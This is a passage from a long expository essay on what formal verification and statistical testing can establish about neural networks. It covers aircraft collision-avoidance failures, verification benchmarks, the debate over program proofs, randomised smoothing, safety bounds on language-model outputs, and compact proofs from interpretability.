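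The researchers worked backwards from all the possible near collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this second by second. If a path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, the system could fail from that point. If every path ended before reaching such a point, the system was safe.

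Bak and Tran limited the number of cases by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. A proof of safety would therefore apply only to this rounded system. They checked any failure by replaying it with the original networks.

Bak and Tran usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder, which is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, jumped from one end of the scale to the other. They suspect this jump caused the failure.

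These failures don't contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues. A network can give the required advice in every situation someone has specified and still produce a sequence of turns that ends in a collision.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000, they found a case at 964 where the original system failed.

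Random simulation also showed that the system was unsafe. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters led to about 17 near collisions on average. When they started with vertical separation and then lost it, the average was 0.07. In 150 million encounters of this second type, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, so a tester might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

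An earlier evaluation of the system had also used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Evaluations like this compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. But a system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### Proofs that include a physical model

A closed-loop proof needs equations that describe how the physical system moves. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and calculates the range of commands the network could give. It then uses the equations to calculate a set containing every state the system could reach before the next command, and repeats the process. Each round starts from the overestimate of the round before, so the bounds can quickly become too loose to prove anything.

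Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such proofs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on twelve benchmarks, with networks of at most a thousand neurons. All four proved that a car whose cruise control uses a network keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, given a narrow range of starting speeds and positions. Two proved that a small four-rotor drone settles at the right altitude; one tool took 33 seconds and the other almost an hour. None could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys its speed limit for 40 seconds, although it did so in simulations. One tool could prove this after halving the range of starting speeds.

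A verification result can depend on what the model assumes about people. One benchmark models a related aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots can follow most of the advice with any of several accelerations. For one starting rate of descent, two tools proved that no near collision would occur in the next ten seconds if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but both found a near collision if the pilot always chose the worst one.

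Whether a property holds can also depend on timing. In a benchmark where a network controls a pendulum, three tools assumed that the network issues a new command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth tool assumed that the network adjusts its command continuously, and it found a case in which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results can be correct because the tools analysed different systems.

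The model is therefore an empirical premise, and engineers must test it by comparing its predictions with measurements of the real system. The cruise control equations, for example, include air resistance but not hills or wet roads. Engineers can allow for such effects by adding an unknown disturbance of limited size to the equations. A larger limit is more likely to cover the real effects, but it makes the property harder to prove. No finite number of test drives can establish that the disturbance always stays within the limit, so the statistical limits of testing also apply to the model. The problem is much greater for proposals to verify advanced AI, because they would need models of far more than a car.

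### The embedding gap

Even with a good physical model, a proof about a network's inputs may not be about the right quantities. Software usually rescales measurements, such as a distance in metres, before they reach the network. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of practical ways to connect proofs about these rescaled numbers with proofs about the rest of the system.

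Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing from the side. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre of the road. The network receives the current reading c and the previous reading p, and outputs a change y in the car's sideways speed. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car never leaves the road under three conditions. The wind speed must never shift by more than 1 per unit of time, the sensor must never be wrong by more than 0.25 metres, and the network must have this property:

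if c and p are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < y + 2c − p < 1.25

But the network actually receives x₀ = (c + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p + 4)/8, which turn readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1. Substituting these into the property gives the version that the verifier has to check:

if x₀ and x₁ are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

A reader couldn't tell from this formula that it is about staying on a road, so a mistake would be easy to miss. Suppose the software in the car used (c + 5)/10 instead. A reading of 3 metres would reach the network as 0.8, which stands for 2.4 metres in the verified property. The proof about the network would still be valid, but the car might leave the road.

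Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle that lets engineers write the property once, in metres, along with the rescaling formula. The tool then translates the property for use in training the network, in the verifier Marabou and in Agda, the program in which the researchers proved that the car stays on the road.

Some inputs are hard to translate exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 1 or 0. Treating the two values as separate cases slows verification, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1, but the verifier might instead return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

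Vehicle connects the network's inputs to sensor readings in metres, but only measurement can show that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The gap between the proved property and the behaviour people care about is much wider for a pedestrian detector, because no simple formula turns a street scene into pixels.

### Assumptions that testing leaves hidden

Testing relies on many of the same assumptions, but a tester doesn't have to write them down. A test set is useful only if its labels are right and its images resemble those the network will see in use. If Tramèr and colleagues had kept the original labels for their altered digits, the certified network would have scored 96%. They discovered the problem by asking people to label the images again.

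People who write a specification have to state such assumptions explicitly. The proof about the car requires limits on the wind and the sensor error, so anyone who relies on it knows what to measure. A simulator also contains assumptions about wind, but they may be stated only in its code. When property 2 failed for 35 of the ACAS Xu networks, someone had to decide whether it was acceptable for a network to repeat its previous advice.

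Some useful properties don't involve a concept like "pedestrian" at all. An engineer can require that a steering command never exceeds a safe limit. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, which is an example of monotonicity:

if x and x′ differ only in income, and x′ has the higher income, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

This property directly states what the bank wants, without using the distance between inputs as a proxy for similarity in meaning. To check it, a verifier can analyse two copies of the network together, one for each applicant. Katz and colleagues used this approach to prove that small changes to the input have only small effects on the output anywhere in the input space, but it worked only for small networks, partly because it doubles the number of ReLUs. Monotonicity is also a weak requirement. A network that gives every applicant the same score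 satisfies it, so the bank would still need data on past loans to test whether the scores predict who repays.

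## Is knowledge gained from a verified program a priori or empirical?

Knowledge of how a verified program will behave on a real machine is empirical, because it depends on facts about the machine and its surroundings that can be learned only by observation. It is less clear whether anyone can know the theorem about the program a priori when a computer found and checked the proof. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about both questions long before anyone verified a neural network.

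In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, called programming "an exact science" and wrote that everything a program would do in a given environment could in principle be deduced from its text. He also acknowledged that the confidence gained from proofs of a program, its compiler and its hardware would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as quoted in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a University at Buffalo bibliography of the debate.

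### Proofs that nobody discusses

In an early attack on this ambition, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem, since published proofs are often wrong. A proof of the four-colour theorem published in 1879 stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake.

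On this account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere without running into contradictions. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would do this for program proofs, which are long, shallow and dull. A proof about one program may not carry over to a program that differs by a single line, so people have little reason to study each other's proofs. If a machine produced a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program and printed "VERIFIED", the programmer could only believe it blindly.

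They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever return "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size. They were wrong about this, since programmers have now verified a whole operating system kernel. The point about readers is still partly right, because hardly anyone reads a verifier's proofs. But people can read and discuss a small proof checker, and one checker can check thousands of proofs, so the social process can apply to the checker instead of to each proof.

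De Millo and colleagues also noted that a specification is a useful check on a program only if the two are written independently. In practice, when a program fails to meet its specification, people often change the specification. Something like this happened with the ACAS Xu property that turned out to be wrong. Changing the specification can be reasonable, but if people adjust it to fit the program, it provides less independent evidence that the program is right.

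### Proofs about a model

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. Smith (1985) used this incident in *The Limits of Correctness* to show what a proof of correctness leaves out.

Designers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters to them. A proof shows that the program satisfies the specification, but not that the model fits the world. If the designers' model contained missiles and radar signals but no moon, they could have proved the program correct and still had the false alarm. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

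A specification can also fail to express what its author wants, even when the subject is pure arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. For 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the author adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Smith's argument also applies to some kinds of testing. A simulator is built on a model too, so a million simulated radar signals would not have included the moon unless somebody had thought to include it. Testing the model itself requires using the system in the real world. Smith pointed out that this kind of test was impossible for the missile defence system the United States was then planning.

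### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further and argued in *Program verification* that verifying programs could not succeed even in principle. He accused supporters of verification of confusing algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about, with programs, which are causes because running one makes a physical machine do something.

Three critics summarised the argument in a letter, and Fetzer accepted their summary as long as its first premise described the view of verification's supporters. With the reasoning filled in, it runs as follows:

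1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform.
2. A proof can give certainty about abstract things but not about physical ones.
3. A program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee how such a program will perform.
5. A proof that falls short of a guarantee is worth little.
6. Therefore, there is little to gain from program verification, and much to lose if people rely on it.

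The critics' summary omits premise 5, which a general case against verification needs. The first four statements imply only that verification can't provide a guarantee, but it might still provide very good evidence.

Premise 2 concerns certainty, which is different from a priori knowledge. A person who multiplies two 20-digit numbers by hand uses only reasoning but may easily get the answer wrong. The same person can be practically certain, from observation, that the desk in front of them exists. So even if all knowledge about running programs is empirical, some of it could be more secure than much a priori knowledge.

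### Which premises do the critics reject?

Bevier, Smith and Young, who wrote the letter with the summary, rejected premise 1. In their view, verification is a physical science whose aim is to predict accurately what programs will do. They also thought that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description was too small to matter much. (This Smith is not the one who wrote about the moon.)

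Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted that proofs are about mathematical models and not directly about machines, but rejected the pessimistic conclusion and so, in effect, premise 5. All applied mathematics has the same limitation. An engineer proves something about equations, and the result holds for a bridge only if the equations describe the bridge well enough. Engineers usually cannot prove that they do, but can have good evidence for it.

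Barwise thought that computers were easier to model than most physical things because people build them and understand how they work. He saw the main difficulty as modelling the environment and the users. He wrote that modelling the solar system is easy compared with modelling a person's beliefs, wishes and skill with a mouse.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) tried to refute statement 4 with a counterexample. A specification may be a logical truth, such as "the output is 7 or it is not 7", and one can prove in a single step that any real program satisfies it. This refutes the claim that nothing at all can be proved about a physical program. But the specification rules out no behaviour, so we learn nothing from the proof about what the program will do. Fetzer could limit the claim to specifications that a machine could violate.

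Paulson (2025) also targets premise 1 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. The argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, and people who verify software don't believe this. For example, the seL4 operating system kernel is fully verified, but its developers still test whether its functions do what people intended, how fast it runs and how it works with other software. They also test configurations the proof doesn't cover and code the proof assumes to be correct.

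Paulson doesn't think tests could replace the proofs either. After a short drive, an experienced driver can predict how a car will handle on a steep hill. But if cars were like software, one might drive well and then explode when exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The spiked network described earlier can fail in the same way.

A later defender of Fetzer, the blogger egdaylight, objects to the claim that whatever people prove about a program will hold when it runs. In this claim, "program" first means a mathematical model and then something in a machine, so the claim needs a further premise that the two match. Barwise and Paulson would agree, so little of the dispute about statement 4 is left. The remaining questions are whether anybody promised a guarantee and how much a proof is worth without one.

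### What was proved about VIPER

In the 1980s, a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. One company promised something close to a guarantee in its promotional material, which said that VIPER came with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

Avra Cohn, who carried out the main proofs at the University of Cambridge, objected to such claims. VIPER's designers had described it at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the circuit. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains how far the proofs had got:

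| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | how each instruction changes the memory and the main registers | the standard for judging the other levels |
| Major state model | the sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | units such as the arithmetic unit, and how data move between them | Cohn worked out the effect of each instruction but did not finish the comparison with the top level |
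| Gate-level design | the logic gates in the circuit | one of the designers checked it by a special kind of simulation |
| Chip | the physical device | no proof is possible |

Even the finished proof did not check VIPER's arithmetic. The top-level specification and the major state model used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what the unit did and would have succeeded even if VIPER had added numbers wrongly.

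The work on VIPER's block model assumed that nobody reset the chip mid-instruction and that the chip didn't time out while waiting for memory. These assumptions were natural because the top-level specification did not mention resets or time-outs. But even a complete proof would not have shown whether the chip reset properly.

Cohn found minor errors in the two most abstract descriptions of VIPER, although the chips themselves did not appear to have them. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when turning a diagram of the block model into formulas. The proofs based on the wrong formulas gave plausible results, and Cohn noticed the mistake only while looking through the formulas unsystematically.

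Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the claim that VIPER was verified down to its gates and found too little evidence to support it. MacKenzie (1991) argued in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy showed people fundamentally disagreed about what "proof" meant.

Cohn agreed with Fetzer that nobody can verify a physical chip, and added that nobody can verify an intention either. But she rejected premise 1 as an account of what verification should promise. She held that anyone who calls a system verified should state the level of detail at which it was verified, the behaviours left out and the assumptions made. By this standard, the claim that "the major state model carries out each instruction as specified" was acceptable, but the advertisement was not. Cohn guessed that such abstract proofs still contributed little to the safety of real systems, but she saw this as a reason to extend them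 to more detailed models.

### Can people know a theorem that only a computer has checked?

Cohn's proofs about the block model had several million elementary steps, too many for anyone to read. Mathematicians had faced this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the proof to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, and nobody has checked them all by hand.

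Fetzer's argument does not apply here, because the theorem is about maps, not the computer. But in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that people know the theorem only empirically. According to Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Tymoczko thought the proof had a hidden premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. This is a claim about equipment, and only experience can support it.

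Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. But this doesn't settle how a particular person knows one. A pupil who believes Pythagoras's theorem only because a teacher said so has empirical grounds for it, even though others know it by proof.

Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, starting from the role of memory in ordinary proofs. On page 40 of a long proof, a mathematician may need a result from page 3 and remember having proved it. The proof uses that result and contains no premise about anyone's memory. The mathematician does not have to test their memory before continuing, and relying on it is not an experiment on their own brain.

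Burge concluded that people have an a priori entitlement to rely on memory unless they have reason to doubt it. An entitlement is a kind of warrant that a person can have without being able to give reasons for the belief, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. Burge extended this to computers. He argued that Appel and Haken could rely on their program as they relied on memory, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. They could still have been wrong, and evidence of a fault in the computer would have removed the entitlement.

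Duede and Davey agree with Burge but limit the argument to transparent computations, where people know what procedure the computer follows and how the code carries it out. A neural network trained to recognise maps that need only four colours would not qualify. Even if it had never made a mistake in tests, its answers about new maps would give people only inductive evidence.

But suppose an AI model writes a complete formal proof that is too long for people to read. A transparent checker can go through it step by step, as a person would. Duede and Davey argue that people can then know the theorem a priori, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof.

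The same reasoning applies to a neural network verifier that produces proof certificates. If a transparent checker accepts a certificate, a user can know a priori, by Burge's standard, that the idealised network has the property. Without a checker, a user who knows that most verifiers in the 2026 competition made at least one error has a reason to doubt the result, and needs some evidence that the particular verifier is reliable.

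Tymoczko's standard is hard to apply consistently. It seems to make long handwritten proofs empirical too, because their readers rely on memory, eyesight and the ink staying the same. Burge's view avoids this problem but makes little practical difference. On either view, people have to test a new program before they trust it, and a known fault undermines its results.

### What can a track record justify?

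If proofs can't guarantee how a machine behaves, people might rely on its track record instead. Symons and Horner (2019) see two obstacles to this in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*. One is that even a short program can run in an enormous number of ways. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way choice every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. At a billion paths a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

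The other obstacle is that standard statistical methods, which treat errors as random variables, may not apply to a program's errors. The errors of a simple thermometer usually follow a pattern that these methods can describe, so about 100 measurements are often enough to test a hypothesis about them. Symons and Horner argue that nobody can ensure that the errors of every program can be treated as random variables, and that even when a program's errors can be, extending the program may change that.

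Neither argument undermines the zero-failure bound described earlier. That bound depends on how many random inputs the program has passed, not on the number of paths. If the program is fixed and the tester draws inputs at random, the random draw makes each test result a random variable. The second obstacle is more serious when the program or its inputs change after testing, because old test results may then be weak evidence about new errors.

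Symons and Horner's main conclusion is that no method can verify all software. One well-known reason is Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, but they also offer a separate proof that does not depend on Turing's. Their conclusion does not rule out methods that work on restricted kinds of program. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and sound and complete verifiers for such networks exist, although they can be far too slow. Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably no working scientist is looking for a method that can verify all software.

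Computational reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues criticised for assuming some of what it should establish, takes a more positive view of track records. It adapts the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works inside. They need signs of reliability, of which Durán lists three kinds:

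- *technical*, such as careful handling of data and sound design and maintenance of the code;
- *scientific*, such as whether the algorithm builds on accepted theories;
- *social*, such as whether the algorithm has stood up to debate among scientists and the public.

Durán's main example shows why technical success is not enough to justify a belief. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that a person's face could justify believing that they are a criminal. A proof that the network was locally robust would not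 have justified that belief either, since it would only have been another technical success.

Formal proofs can count as signs of reliability on this account, alongside good test results and expert approval. The debate that De Millo and colleagues found missing from program proofs also counts. But Durán defines reliability by frequency, so a reliable algorithm is one that tends to give more scientifically valuable outputs than worthless ones. This definition fits a test record, and perhaps trust in a proof checker, but it does not capture a proof's added guarantee that a certain kind of failure never occurs within a given set of inputs.

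### Verified knowledge as a conditional

Cohn observed that a formal theorem states its assumptions openly, as the "if" part of an "if … then" statement, and that informal summaries tend to leave them out. For a neural network, the full statement would be:

The network will behave as people want if the machine holds the weights that the verifier analysed, its arithmetic matches what the proof assumes, the checker worked, and the specification fits the situation.

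Consider again the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose output is never more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Suppose that y sets the current in a motor, in amperes, and that the motor's owner wants to know that the network will never make it overheat. This follows from five claims:

| Claim | Kind | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| For every x from −1 to 1, the exact output is at most 1 | mathematical | a proof |
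| The controller holds the weights used in the proof | empirical | reading the weights back from the controller and comparing them |
| Rounding and other errors never add more than 0.5 | empirical | a proof based on the rules for rounding, and tests that the chip follows them |
| x always stays between −1 and 1 | empirical | measurements of the sensor, or code that cuts off larger values |
| The motor doesn't overheat at 1.5 amperes or less | empirical | running motors at that current |

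The conclusion that the network can't make the motor overheat follows deductively from the five claims. But four of them need support from observation, so the owner's knowledge of the conclusion is empirical.

The table has no row for the checker because this network is simple enough for a person to prove the first claim by hand. For a larger network, a checker would provide the evidence for that claim. Tymoczko would then count "the checker worked" as another empirical premise, while Burge would say that people may take it for granted unless they have reason to doubt it. Their disagreement affects only the first row, so both would call the conclusion about the motor empirical.

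### Is a proof then just another kind of test?

The conclusion is empirical either way, which raises the question of whether verifying the network differs in principle from testing it. Suppose the owner tests the real controller and motor on 10,000 inputs drawn at random, and the motor never overheats. The test automatically includes the controller's weights and rounding, but the owner has to assume that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

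Now suppose that every empirical assumption behind the proof and the tests is true. The proof then implies that the network will never make the motor overheat. The tests let the owner conclude with 95% confidence that it will do so on at most 0.03% of inputs. The spiked version of the network would almost certainly pass these tests too, yet it can produce a current of 2.5 amperes. So even if the owner knew that all the empirical assumptions were true, the tests would not rule out overheating, whereas the proof would.

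The two methods also differ in where their uncertainty comes from. In a valid deduction, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Suppose the owner puts the chance of an error at 0.01% for the mathematical claim, 0.1% each for the weights and the arithmetic, and 1% each for the input range and the motor's limit. The conclusion then has at most a 2.21% chance of being false. Almost all of this comes from the sensor and the motor, so the owner should measure those more carefully rather than look for a better verifier, which would hardly reduce the total.

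If the network makes the motor overheat, at least one of the five claims must be false, and the owner can check each of them. A single failure after 10,000 successful tests is less informative. It may mean that the inputs have changed, but it is also consistent with everything the owner concluded from the tests, which allow for a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

How much these differences matter depends on the weakest premise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian detector's specification leaves out some dangerous situation. Reducing the doubt about the mathematics from 1% to 0.01% would then matter little, and the developers would probably learn more from driving the car on a test track.

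## Can proof and sampling be combined?

Proof and sampling can be combined. A theorem can extend the result of a random sample to untested inputs, and a proof can establish averages that people normally measure by testing. Some researchers also hope to estimate such averages by reasoning from a network's weights, without running the network.

### Randomised smoothing

A Lipschitz constant can carry test results over to untested inputs, but the limits we can prove for large networks are usually far too high to be useful. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by turning the network into a new classifier that has a low limit by construction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a version that works like this:

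1. Make many copies of an image x and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original network on every copy and count the votes for each class.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. Choose the bound so that it has at most a small chance α of being too high.
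4. If p is above 1/2, certify that the winner is the same for every image within a straight-line distance R of x, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

This works because the noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on x. Changing the image moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the winning class can't lose all its votes at once. It loses them fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Since a fraction p of the original cloud lies on the near side, this boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The class keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for any network, and that nobody can certify a larger radius from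 the vote probabilities alone.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, that all 100,000 copies get the same class, and that α is 0.001. Then

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

This is the zero-failure bound again, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8, so R is about 1.9. If 1% of the votes went to other classes, R would be only about 1.1. Extra copies help very little, since even a million unanimous votes would raise R only to about 2.2.

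The zero-failure bound usually depends on the doubtful premise that the test inputs resemble those the network receives in use. Smoothing doesn't need this premise, because the theorem is about Gaussian noise and the tester generates the noise. The tester only has to trust that the computer's random numbers behave like independent Gaussian ones. The votes can come from the deployed network, with its rounding errors, because the theorem assumes nothing about the network.

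However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which always gives the class that noisy copies are most likely to get. The original network might still change its answer right next to x. Nobody can run the smoothed classifier exactly, because that would take infinitely many votes. Instead, a program takes a finite vote and gives no answer if the result is too close. In one experiment with photographs, it gave no answer 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make the program give no answer by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

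Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. The smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy also fell across these radii, from 67% to 57% to 44%, because larger radii need more noise. A change of size 1 can take one colour value from zero to its maximum, or shift each of 1,000 values by about 3% of that range. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

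In 2019 randomized smoothing was the only method that could certify networks for full-size photographs. Verifiers have since improved, but smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it still works for networks of any size if the user has enough computing power for the runs. It also works with noise that isn't Gaussian and with data other than images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended it to attacks that change the labels of training examples.

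### Bounds on harmful answers

A tester may want to know the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The methods for rare failures described earlier mostly estimate this probability without a guaranteed bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound that is certain and an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence.

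The upper bound comes from sampling answers, much like the zero-failure bound. The lower bound comes from the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of beginning with "Sure" and then a 0.2 chance of continuing with something harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Each further harmful continuation the search finds raises this bound, which never exceeds the true probability.

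There are too many possible answers to examine them all, so the search prioritises beginnings that are likely and whose internal values resemble those of known harmful answers. If these criteria are poor guides to where the harmful answers are, the lower bound will still be true but too low to be useful.

The bounds require a test for which answers are harmful, such as a person's judgement, another model or a list of words. Once an answer becomes harmful, it must still count as harmful however it continues. The bounds also apply only to one prompt, one maximum length and one set of rules for choosing tokens.

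The table shows the bounds from four experiments with a maximum length of 128 tokens, in which the model always chose among the ten most likely tokens.

| Request | Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive | Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Ingredients of an explosive | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Software for hacking a neighbour's wi-fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
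| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

These bounds are very loose. Even in the best case, the upper bound is about 120,000 times the lower one. This is partly because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 to 70 sampled answers. With 10,000 harmless answers, the upper bound would fall to about 0.04%.

The lower bound, which is the new part of the method, can prove that a harmful answer is possible, but it can't show that a model is safe. Evidence of safety still has to come from the upper bound, which relies on ordinary sampling. The results also depend on how harm is defined. The first three experiments used lists of forbidden terms. In the wi-fi experiment, some answers that counted as harmful warned that hacking was illegal and then named a common networking tool.

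### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works can lead to a proof about its accuracy that takes less computation than running the network on every possible input.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers studied the weights and found that the networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it. The networks then copy whatever they attend to, which is nearly always the largest number.

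A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, in the input 12, 5, 40, 31, the combined influence of the 12 and the 5 lies, roughly speaking, between that of two 12s and that of two 5s. So if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 31 and 5, 5, 40, 31, it must also be right on the original.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They analyse parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each.

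| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Analyse parts separately, with regrouping | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Analyse parts separately, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, so only the strength of the proof changes. The regrouping in the table deals with a problem that also affects interval bounds, where the worst cases for two parts may be unable to occur together. For example, the true minimum of −10y + (10y + z), where y and z are each 0 or 1, is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because y is 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. If we first move 10y from the second term to the first, the two minimums add up to 0.

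As with the search for harmful answers, a wrong idea about how the network works makes the bound weaker but not false. The bound can therefore be used to test the idea. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simple description better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on compact proofs and describes such proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism.

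The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof was not useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might rely on what typically happens instead of the worst case.

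### Estimating an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to combine proof and sampling. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when three conditions hold at once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ samples to observe a disaster, but only about 3 million to estimate the three chances separately.

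The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and in about the same time. If sampling runs the network N times, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For the conjecture to hold, the structural algorithm's error must be no larger than this when it runs for roughly as long as those N runs would take.

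The algorithm also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and needn't make sense to people. To keep the explanation from just containing the answer, the conjecture requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version of the conjecture, another algorithm can also find the explanation during training, in about the time training takes.

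The estimates must be "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of this term, but the idea is that the estimates should come from deduction rather than induction. Suppose a network outputs either 0 or 1, nothing in its known structure suggests an output of 1, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for its average output. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs, with no assumption about the rest, so it would be 100/2ⁿ if there were 2ⁿ possible inputs. It could be 1 only if it were based on an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

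### Neither a proof nor a sample
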